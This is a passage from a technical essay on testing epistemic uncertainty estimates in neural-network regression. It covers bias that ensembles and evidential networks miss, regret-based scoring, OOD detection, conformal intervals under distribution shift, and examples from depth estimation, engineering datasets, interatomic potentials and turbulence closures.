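Jiménez and colleagues found the same problem inside the training range. Their test function oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth and noisy on the right. They estimated its reference distribution by training 200 networks, ten initialisations on each of 20 training sets, and compared eight methods with it. The table gives some of their averages over the test inputs. I squared their average bias to put it in the same units as the variances. The average of the squared bias is at least as large.

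| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 examples | Squared bias, 100 examples | Epistemic variance, 500 examples | Squared bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

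With 100 examples, all four methods estimated less than a quarter of the reference variance, and their squared bias was larger than their estimated variance. The evidential network had the lowest uncertainty and the largest bias. These results are averages over five runs, and the ensemble's epistemic variance differed considerably between runs.

Bias also distorts the noise estimate. For a network that learns its own noise variance, Jiménez and colleagues give the expected result as

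E[σ̂²(x)] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

At x = 0.2, the true function is about −0.91 and the noise variance is 0.0016. A network that smooths out the oscillations and predicts 0 at that point learns a noise variance of about 0.83, which is about 500 times too high. A user would wrongly conclude that neither more data nor a better model could help, although a better model would remove nearly all of the error.

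The formula holds only where there are training examples, because errors can raise the noise estimate only if they are part of the training loss. At x = 6 on the cubic, the networks' shared error of 56 affects neither their spread nor their noise estimates.

Jiménez and colleagues divide the bias into two parts. Approximation error arises when no setting of the weights can represent the true function, which is rarely the main problem for a large network. Estimation bias comes from limited data and regularisation. Regularisation also reduces variance, so it can lower the epistemic estimate while making predictions worse.

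Deep ensembles also miss the data variance, because their members all train on the same examples. To check this on real data, Jiménez and colleagues split 1.2 million records of New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of the trip duration. The variance of the 500 networks' predictions averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. An ensemble gave 0.0083, which is 64% of the total but 86% of the procedural part. The researchers advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove.

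### More examples should leave less epistemic uncertainty

A simpler check, which needs no reference distribution, is whether epistemic uncertainty inside the training range shrinks as the training set grows. On the cubic, with a noise variance of 9 and about ten effective parameters, the variance of the fitted curve should be roughly 90/N for N examples, which gives 0.9 for 100 examples, 0.09 for 1,000 and 0.009 for 10,000. A researcher can train on all three sizes and see whether the epistemic variance falls at roughly this rate.

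The check applies only inside the training range. More training examples between −4 and 4 make the networks' slopes at the edge more similar, so the spread of their predictions at x = 6 will probably fall as well, but the bias of about 56 will remain. A falling uncertainty score at x = 6 is therefore not a sign of improvement.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* found that the epistemic uncertainty of evidential classifiers stayed almost constant as the number of training examples grew, even though accuracy rose. The paper proves that this happens because, for a wide class of losses, the best possible output at an input is a fixed distribution, namely the prior updated with 1/λ observations at that input. With λ = 0.01, that is 100 observations, however many training examples there are.

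The proof also covers the regression losses of Malinin and colleagues and of the Natural Posterior Network. It does not cover the loss of Amini and colleagues, so the evidence there has to come from experiments, such as the small one in the table above. When Jiménez and colleagues increased the number of examples from 100 to 500, the reference variance fell by about two thirds, but the evidential network's epistemic variance rose from 0.003 to 0.013. Two sample sizes and five runs are not much evidence, but the epistemic variance should have fallen too.

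The same paper proposes a remedy based on redrawing the data. The researchers trained 100 classifiers on random 80% subsets of the training set, then trained a single evidential network to reproduce the distribution of the classifiers' predictions. The resulting epistemic uncertainty did shrink with more data. This method requires training 101 networks, although each prediction still takes one pass. A regression version would inherit the bias of the networks it copies.

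### What a loss on outcomes can determine

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman examined the common source of these failures in two theoretical papers. In the first, from 2022, they required that a learned distribution over predictions become less uncertain as the sample grows and shrink to a single point with unlimited data. They argued that a common evidential loss for classification violates one requirement or the other, depending on λ.

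The case without a penalty is easy to see in regression. Suppose that a network outputs a distribution for μ with centre m and variance v, and that the loss is the squared error averaged over this distribution. For an outcome y, the average is

(y − m)² + v

The variance v increases the loss regardless of the outcome, so training pushes it to zero, even after ten examples. The outer loss in the experiment by Jürgens and colleagues collapsed for this reason.

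*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* reports errors in the 2022 proofs for losses with a penalty. Correcting them invalidates the claim that a very small λ violates the first requirement, but strengthens the claim about a large λ, because the distribution never shrinks to a point for any positive λ.

In the second paper, from 2023, Bengs and colleagues examined whether a better loss could exist. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The negative log-likelihood is proper for ordinary forecasts, but Bengs and colleagues argued that virtually no scoring rule is proper for distributions over forecasts.

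Two forecasters both assume normally distributed noise. One is certain that the mean is 0 and the noise variance is 18. The other believes that the noise variance is 9 and is uncertain about the mean, giving it a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9. Both therefore predict the same distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 18. Any given answer has the same expected score under both beliefs, so no scoring rule based only on the outcome can make each forecaster's honest answer the uniquely best one.

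This result covers losses that compare the network's output with observed outcomes. It does not cover the remedy above, which trains the network towards an explicit target distribution, such as the predictions of 100 networks. Evidential regression, as Amini and colleagues designed it, has no such target.

### Scoring uncertainty by regret

The reference distribution leaves out bias, and a researcher who knows the true function can include it. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, build on regret, the difference between the loss of a model's prediction and the loss of the best possible prediction. With squared error, the noise cancels and the regret at x is

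E[(y − f̂(x))²] − E[(y − f(x))²] = (f̂(x) − f(x))²

On the cubic, the regret at x = 6 is the full 3,136. A model in use can't compute this, because it requires the true function, but a Bayesian model can compute its expected regret. For squared error, the expected regret is the variance of the predicted mean, which is the usual epistemic variance. Franc and Paplham prove that, when only avoidable error counts, the best rule is to decline to predict wherever the expected regret exceeds a fixed threshold.

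The worked example uses a straight-line function, ten training inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a noise variance of 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². The noise is lowest at x = −8, where there are almost certainly no training data. If the model predicts only where the noise variance is at most 1, it accepts inputs between about −12.7 and −3.3, a range that contains fewer than one in a thousand inputs. If it predicts only where the expected regret is at most 1, it accepts inputs between about −2 and 1.5 for a typical sample, which is where the training examples are.

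In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) use regret to grade uncertainty scores. They sort the inputs by score, accept the least uncertain share and compute the average regret of the accepted inputs. They then average this over all shares and rescale the result so that a perfect ordering gets 0 and a random ordering gets 1.

If a network fits the cubic inside the training range and follows the tangent outside it, its regrets at x = 1, 3, 5 and 6 are 0, 0, 169 and 3,136. A score that ranks the inputs in this order gets 0, while one that ranks x = 6 as less uncertain than x = 5 gets 0.41. Both have an AUROC of 1 because they rank the two inputs outside the training range above the two inside it.

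The right way to grade a score still depends on what the user wants to avoid. If the user wants to avoid all large errors, whatever their cause, the best score is the noise variance plus the regret. Paplhám and colleagues prove that for any mix of limits on error and regret, the best score is a weighted sum of noise variance and regret, with at least as much weight on the regret. On the plain cubic, the noise is the same everywhere, so the sum and the regret rank the inputs identically. The test can't show which of them a score follows, which is one more reason to vary the noise.

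Measuring regret outside simulations requires several outcomes for the same input, which most datasets lack. Paplhám and colleagues used images that many people had labelled and treated the distribution of the labels as the true distribution. Regret also combines every cause of a wrong prediction, so it doesn't show whether more data or a different network would help.

### OOD detection asks something else

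Paplhám and colleagues point out that the OOD detection score with the highest possible AUROC is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), where p_id is the density of the familiar inputs and p_ood that of the unfamiliar ones. The ratio does not depend on the outcomes. On the cubic, it is zero inside the training range and infinite between 4 and 6. The tangent misses the curve by 0.12 at x = 4.1 and by 56 at x = 6, but both inputs have the same score.

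Conversely, an ordinary input in a region that the network fits badly has a high regret and a low density ratio. Paplhám and colleagues, citing Li and colleagues (2025), add that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the training data grow, while the density ratio does not. In D'Angelo and Henning's thought experiment, where only two functions are possible, a model rightly has no epistemic uncertainty about an input a thousand units from its data, but a good OOD detector should flag that input.

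Paplhám and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice by ranking fourteen methods on both OOD detection and regret. On small photographs with about fifty human labels each, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for moderately unfamiliar images and 0.04 for very unfamiliar ones. The regret ranking was stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between seeds. On eight other image collections, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.21, leaving out three collections where the regret ranking was unstable. The correlations were higher, 0.64 and 0.47, for estimating people's ages from their faces, the problem closest to regression. A method that does well at OOD detection may therefore be poor at finding its own avoidable errors.

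On the collections where the researchers could test true regret, they generally found more useful examples to label by using simple scores, such as the entropy of the prediction. Regret measures the error at one input, while the value of a label depends on how much it improves predictions overall. On the cubic, regret is large at x = 6, but an example there is of little use to someone who only needs predictions for inputs between −4 and 4.

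Defenders of evidential methods can reply that many uses need only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty, and their critics partly agree. Jürgens and colleagues note that OOD detection requires only relative uncertainty, which they think probably explains why evidential methods do well at it. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* also accepts them as efficient OOD detectors, and reports that smaller values of λ always improved detection on images.

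This reply answers the objection about scale but not the one about bias. In the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was low where its predictions were worst, so the ranking was wrong too.

A correct ranking also does not always lead to correct intervals after rescaling. In the tangent example, the ensemble ranks the inputs correctly, but its error is 2.6 standard deviations at x = 5, 5.6 at x = 6 and 21.6 at x = 10. Multiplying the standard deviations by a constant that makes the band just reach the curve at x = 5 leaves the band far too narrow at x = 10, while a constant chosen to reach the curve at x = 10 makes the band eight times too wide at x = 5.

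## Testing on real data whose inputs have shifted

With real data, researchers can collect outcomes for inputs unlike the training data and check whether the model was less certain about them, whether its intervals contained the outcomes, and whether its most uncertain predictions were its least accurate. They usually can't measure the regret or the bias that all the networks share.

### Choosing a shift and keeping it out of tuning

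The best shift to test is one that will occur when the model is used. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests one such shift on each of seven public datasets. It trains models of concrete strength on samples up to 28 days old and tests them on older ones. For power-plant output, it trains models on the coolest three quarters of the recorded hours and tests them on the hottest quarter. Other tests use faster ships, a new type of engine fault, or the first winter of an air-pollution sensor.

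They also built a milder version, in which each example joins the training side with probability

1 / (1 + exp(1.5z))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the shift variable lies above its mean. An example one standard deviation below the mean has an 82% chance of joining the training side, and one the same distance above has an 18% chance. Both sides then cover the whole range, but most test examples come from the upper end. Comparing a random split, this soft shift and the hard cut shows how quickly a method gets worse.

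Some datasets have no obvious shift variable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses an algorithm to sort the inputs into two clusters, then trains mostly on the more spread-out cluster and tests mostly on the other. This needs no expert knowledge, but it is harder to say what real situation the split represents. The gap splits of Foong, Li and colleagues, which hold out the middle third of the data along one input, have the same advantage and drawback.

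Splitting data needs extra care when it includes repeated measurements of the same unit. Lawal and colleagues had thousands of readings from a few hundred simulated jet engines, and several of their methods used held-out readings to set the width of prediction intervals. When those readings came from engines that the model had also trained on, the intervals were 10–30% narrower and covered 2 to 6 percentage points fewer outcomes on new engines than when the held-out engines were separate. Keeping all of an engine's readings in either the training set or the held-out set avoids this.

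As on the cubic test, the shifted data must not be used to choose settings. Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on training-side data only, then measured the rank correlation between the improvement there and the improvement on the test data. It was 0.33 for the random split, 0.40 for the soft shift and 0.04 for the hard shift. Under the hard shift, the tuned model beat the default settings in only 49% of cases.

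The choice of kernel can greatly affect a Gaussian process's intervals on shifted data. For ship engines, the common RBF kernel gave intervals that covered every outcome in the shifted test set, but they were twice as wide as the target's range. Tuning selected kernels that assume rougher functions, and coverage fell to 80%. For the heating of buildings, tuning the kernel raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

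### Three measurements that can disagree

Besides AUROC and coverage, tests on real data can use the rank correlation between uncertainty and absolute error, which measures whether the least certain predictions have the largest errors. The correlation is 1 if ranking the inputs by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and −1 if the orders are opposite.

Suppose that a model's errors on four shifted inputs are 3, 6, 12 and 24, and that every familiar input has a standard deviation of 0.5. Three models with the same predictions could report these uncertainties:

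| Standard deviations on the shifted inputs | AUROC | Coverage of 95% intervals | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 15, 15, 15, 15 | 1 | 100% | undefined |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 1 | 50% | −1 |

All three models detect the shift perfectly. Multiplying by a suitable constant is enough to give good intervals for the model with standard deviations of 1, 2, 4 and 8, but not for the model that reports its smallest standard deviation where its error is largest. The model that reports a standard deviation of 15 everywhere has safe intervals, but they don't help anyone decide which prediction to check.

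The deep ensemble in the engineering benchmark resembles the first row. Under hard shift, its interval width had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with its error, but its 95% intervals covered only 60% of outcomes. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling the intervals might restore coverage, but they did not test whether a factor learned from familiar data would also suit the shifted data.

A shift can also be easy to detect and nearly harmless. On the power-plant data, the typical error in the hottest hours was only 1.4 times its usual size, while on the yacht-hull data it grew 70-fold at higher speeds. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1 on both, because AUROC doesn't use the outcomes.

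### Indoor photographs and outdoor driving

The best-known test of evidential regression under a real shift is estimating depth from photographs. Amini and colleagues trained networks on more than 27,000 images of rooms to predict the inverse of each pixel's distance from the camera, which is small for distant objects. The evidential version produced four maps per image, one each for γ, ν, α and β. Amini and colleagues trained each model three times and compared the results with dropout and ensembles.

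The researchers reported calibration errors of 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout, where 0 is perfect. They measured these on rooms that the networks had not seen but that came from the same collection as the training images, so the results don't show how well calibrated the networks are on unfamiliar data. The evidential network's average error also fell steadily as they removed its least certain pixels, so its uncertainty ranked indoor errors well.

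The shifted inputs for the same networks were photographs from ApolloScape, a collection of outdoor driving scenes. Each image's score was the average entropy of the predicted distributions. For a normal distribution, entropy is the logarithm of the standard deviation plus a constant, so a higher score means wider predictions. The evidential network's scores were clearly higher on the outdoor images, and it separated the two sets of images about as well as the other methods did.

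This is evidence only that the model's uncertainty is higher on the outdoor images than on the indoor ones. Amini and colleagues did not report errors or coverage for the outdoor images, although their conclusion mentions "calibrated uncertainty on OOD data". The shift is also extreme, since streets differ from kitchens in colour, lighting and layout. A score based on average brightness might also separate the two sets, so it would be a sensible baseline.

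They also altered the indoor images by changing every pixel's value by a small amount in the direction that increases the loss. The true depths are still known for these images, so uncertainty can be compared with error. Both rose steadily with the size of the change.

The cost comparison favours the evidential network:

| Method | Weights and biases | Seconds per prediction | Root mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
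|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 7.8 million | 0.003 | 0.024 | −1.13 |
| Dropout, 5 passes | 7.8 million | 0.031 | 0.031 | −1.23 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 39.2 million | 0.010 | 0.023 | −1.08 |

The reported spread is about 0.03 for each error and 0.3 for each likelihood, so the three methods are hard to tell apart on quality. They do differ in speed and memory.

Meinert and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with the original code, found the epistemic standard deviation nearly equal to s, the width of the predictive distribution. The formulas for the two explain how this can happen. The ratio of their squares is

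epistemic variance / s² = α / ((α − 1)(1 + ν))

If ν is much smaller than 1 and α is similar at every pixel, the ratio of the epistemic score to the total width is nearly constant. Both then rank the pixels the same way, so the epistemic score adds no information to the total width. If α is also large, the two are nearly equal in size. The score 1/√ν, which does not contain the width, was less helpful on this task.

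Meinert and colleagues trained an ordinary mean-variance network, and it also separated streets from rooms, as expected if the width is what separates them. They suggest that the predicted width greatly exceeds the true noise wherever the model fits badly, so when the noise is small, the width serves as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

The outdoor test therefore supports the claim that an evidential network can flag a drastic change of scene with little computation. A network that can't separate missing knowledge from noise also passes the test, so passing isn't evidence that the evidential network has separated them.

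### Shifted images with known outcomes

Measuring coverage under shift requires known outcomes for the shifted inputs. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) collects eight image datasets that include these outcomes and adds four variants. Each dataset has between 6,592 and 20,614 small training images, with one number to predict per image.

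They tested ten methods, all based on the same type of network. For each method, they trained 20 models and averaged the results over five evaluations. Before testing, they adjusted every method's 90% intervals to cover exactly 90% of a validation set drawn from the training conditions. A large drop below 90% on the test set is therefore due to the shift, not to intervals that were too narrow from the start.

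The table gives the coverage in percent for some of the methods. The conformal method uses one fixed interval width, and the ensemble has five mean-variance networks. The density check withholds a prediction if the network's internal representation of the image is unlike those of the training images. The number in brackets is the share of images for which the density check allowed a prediction.

| Task and shift | Conformal | One mean-variance network | Ensemble | One network with density check |
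|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cells, no shift | 91 | 90 | 90 | 91 (95) |
| Counting cells, trained on 50–150, tested on 1–200 | 55 | 54 | 59 | 89 (54) |
| Angle of a chair, trained on 15–75°, tested on 0–90° | 62 | 62 | 62 | 90 (66) |
| Angle of a chair, trained without 30–60° | 66 | 69 | 73 | 91 (65) |
| Regional wealth from satellite images, new countries | 87 | 84 | 87 | 85 (94) |
| Heart volume, trained on contracted hearts, tested on filled ones | 60 | 73 | 80 | 75 (71) |
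| Size of skin lesions, Austria to Australia | 71 | 80 | 82 | 82 (85) |
| Area of cell nuclei, new hospital | 84 | 59 | 55 | 60 (91) |
| Area of buildings, US cities to rural Austria | 64 | 70 | 81 | 77 (65) |

Some of these averages combine high coverage inside the training range with almost none outside it. Two thirds of the tested chair angles lie inside the training range of 15 to 75°. If the intervals contain 90% of those, they account for 60 points of coverage, so a total of 62% means that the intervals contain only about one in twenty of the angles outside the range. The same calculation for the cell counts gives the ensemble a coverage of about a quarter outside the training range.

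The density check worked almost perfectly on the synthetic images of cells and chairs, where it rejected roughly the share of images that lay outside the training range. On real images it helped much less. For the heart scans, it withheld 29% of the predictions, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75% because the scans it flagged as unusual were mostly not the ones with the worst intervals. Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why the synthetic and real images differ so much, and suggest that real images need better models of which images resemble the training data.

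The ensemble often had the best coverage among the methods that always make a prediction, but it did worst on the images from a new hospital, where the fixed-width conformal method did best. The comparison did not include dropout or evidential regression.

### Engineering data along a shift variable

The October 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues does include dropout among its twelve methods. Neither benchmark includes evidential regression, so they don't show how well evidential intervals cover the true values under a measured shift. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for six of the methods, averaged over the seven datasets.

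| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift | Interval width under hard shift, as a share of the target's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Gaussian process with conformal adjustment | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 29% |
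| Boosted trees with conformal intervals | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |

The Gaussian processes have the highest coverage under hard shift partly because their intervals are very wide. Dropout's intervals are narrower than the ensemble's but have higher coverage, which is surprising given dropout's failures in gaps. The order of the methods changes from dataset to dataset. Lawal and colleagues also scored the intervals by their width plus 40 times the distance by which they missed, and no method was best on more than two datasets. A statistical test found no consistent ranking under hard shift (p = 0.63), although with seven datasets the test could detect only large differences.

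Under soft shift, the ensemble covered 91% of the outcomes overall but 81% in the worst subgroup. For the concrete, yacht and ship-engine data, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, so coverage was worst for the inputs furthest from most of the training data.

Coverage tended to fall more where prediction error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across all methods and datasets. The building data show why intervals that follow the training data fail. At the highest share of window area, which no training example had, the average heating load was 25.4 kWh per square metre. A forest of decision trees predicted 22.8, the value it had learned for the largest share in its training data, and its intervals covered 2% of the outcomes. The ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5.

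The air-pollution sensor is a harder case because its winter readings look ordinary. For each input, at most 1.6% of them lie outside the range of the earlier readings. But the relation between the readings and the true carbon monoxide concentration changed. In one run, the Gaussian process's intervals covered 69–74% of the outcomes in each month from December to March, compared with 93–97% on held-out hours from before the change. An uncertainty score computed from the inputs can barely detect this kind of change, so someone has to measure new outcomes to notice the problem.

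### Why conformal intervals lose their guarantee

Conformal prediction is popular because its intervals have a proven coverage rate. In the simplest version, the developer sets aside calibration examples, records the model's absolute error on each, and uses a high quantile of those errors as the half-width of every interval. For a 95% interval with 99 calibration examples, the half-width is the 95th smallest error. If a new example comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. This holds however inaccurate the model is.

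The proof needs the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. A shift breaks this condition because errors on unfamiliar inputs tend to rank among the largest. On the cubic test with a noise standard deviation of 3, a perfect fit inside the training range gives an interval half-width of about 5.9. At x = 6, the tangent is off by 56, so the interval essentially never contains the outcome.

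*SteelAgent* (2026) tested a system for predicting the properties of steel on an entire held-out data source. The system's 90% conformal intervals for tensile strength covered only about 38% of the outcomes, 52.4 percentage points below the target.

Decisions based on such intervals can also be wrong. *SteelAgent* converts an interval into the probability that a batch meets a minimum strength by assuming normally distributed errors. For a predicted strength of 520 MPa, a minimum of 500 MPa and a 90% interval with a half-width of 33 MPa, the implied standard deviation is 33 / 1.645, or about 20 MPa, and the probability is 84%. If the interval really covers only 38% of outcomes, the standard deviation is about 67 MPa and the probability is 62%.

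A weighted version of conformal prediction can restore the guarantee if only the mix of inputs has changed. It gives each calibration example a weight equal to the ratio of its density under the new conditions to its density under the old ones. The new input gets a weight too, and because its error is unknown, the method treats it as infinitely large. If 99 calibration examples have a weight of 1 and the new input has a weight w, a finite 95% interval exists only if

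99 / (99 + w) ≥ 0.95

which requires w to be at most 5.2. Beyond that, the interval is infinite, and the method in effect declines to predict.

In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the weighted method declined to answer for 98% of the shifted inputs in the five datasets where the shift variable went beyond its training range. Declining is right there because the calibration errors contain no information about that region. The predictions it does make can still be unreliable. On the concrete data, it answered for only 3% of the inputs, about eight per run, and covered 67% of those outcomes.

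Under soft shift, where the method should work, it still declined on 54% of the building data and 76% of the yacht data. In both datasets, a few calibration examples had most of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is smaller when the weight is concentrated in fewer examples. If ten of 100 examples have a weight of 10 and the others have none, it is 10. It was 12 for the building data and 7 for the yacht data. The researchers had designed the shift and knew the exact weights, so they repeated the calculation with them. The method declined slightly more often, on 28% of inputs instead of 26%, so errors in estimating the weights were not the cause.

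Weighting can't help with the pollution sensor, because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. A developer then needs information from outside the old data, such as a physical law or a few new measurements.

### Interatomic potentials and turbulence

Chemists use neural networks called interatomic potentials to predict the forces between atoms, because exact calculations are slow. The networks learn from a limited set of atomic arrangements, and a simulation can easily reach arrangements outside that set. Researchers therefore use several networks and run a new exact calculation whenever their predictions disagree.

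Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, tested ensemble uncertainty estimates on four systems. For liquid water, they trained on the quarter of the arrangements with the lowest energy and tested on the rest. For benzene, they trained on the lowest sixth. For an aluminium surface, they trained at temperatures up to 1,000 K and also tested at 1,500 K. The ensembles were often overconfident, and Kahle and Zipoli conclude that each system and network design needs its own calibration.

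Their simplest case, two atoms in a vacuum, makes the cause visible. The energy depends only on the distance r between the atoms:

E(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

with ε = 10.34 meV and σ = 0.34 nm. The energy has a minimum near 0.38 nm and rises towards zero as the atoms move apart. Kahle and Zipoli trained eight networks on ten points between about 0.35 and 0.45 nm. Beyond 0.45 nm, all eight networks went wrong in much the same way. The direction of the error depended on the type of unit. Networks with tanh units predicted energies that were too low, while those with ReLU units predicted energies that were too high, probably because they continued the slope at the last training points.

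Such a shared error can be large. At 0.45 nm, the energy is −6.3 meV and the slope is 64 meV per nm. A straight line from there reaches +3.4 meV at 0.6 nm, where the true energy is −1.3 meV. The error is almost half the depth of the energy well, but an ensemble of networks that all follow this line would give an uncertainty of zero there.

Kahle and Zipoli found that mixing different types of units at random within each network made the predictions more varied beyond 0.45 nm, without extra computation. They also sampled the weights of a Bayesian network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and found evidence that it can give better uncertainty estimates than an ensemble. The sampling took 10,000 steps of simulated dynamics for a network with only about 200 weights and ten data points, so it remains unclear whether the method is practical for real potentials.

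They judged the uncertainties by how well these select arrangements for new calculations. Recall is the share of arrangements with large errors that the ensemble flags, and precision is the share of flagged arrangements that do have large errors. If recall is low, the simulation continues with wrong forces. If precision is low, it wastes computing time on unnecessary calculations. The uncertainty threshold can differ from the error threshold, so an ensemble that is too confident by the same factor everywhere can still be useful. Lowering the uncertainty threshold doesn't help when all the networks make the same mistake, because they disagree no more than they do on good predictions.

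Ensembles did better in a study of turbulence. Calculating every small eddy in a simulation of air or water usually takes too much computing, so engineers represent them with formulas called closures. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained small networks to imitate one such formula, which calculates three coefficients from the local rates of strain and rotation. Since the formula is known, they could check predictions outside the training data exactly.

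Grogan and colleagues found that a Gaussian process had an error of 0.00002 inside the training data, against 0.0005 for an ensemble of 40 networks. Outside the training data, the Gaussian process's advantage in accuracy nearly disappeared, and the ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood in both regions they tested. They rank the Gaussian process first for accuracy, followed by the ensemble, a variational Bayesian network and dropout.

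The computation needed to train an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of examples, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much computation. The 40 networks in this ensemble have 963 weights and biases each, or 38,520 in total, so the ensemble needs little computation. Grogan and colleagues consider ensembles the most practical choice for larger closures.

Dropout's last place deserves less weight because the paper reports a dropout rate of 0.1%. Unless this is a typo for 0.1 (10%), the networks almost never switched a unit off. For the same contributions from the units, the formula for a dropout network's spread gives a band about a tenth as wide at a rate of 0.1% as at 10%.
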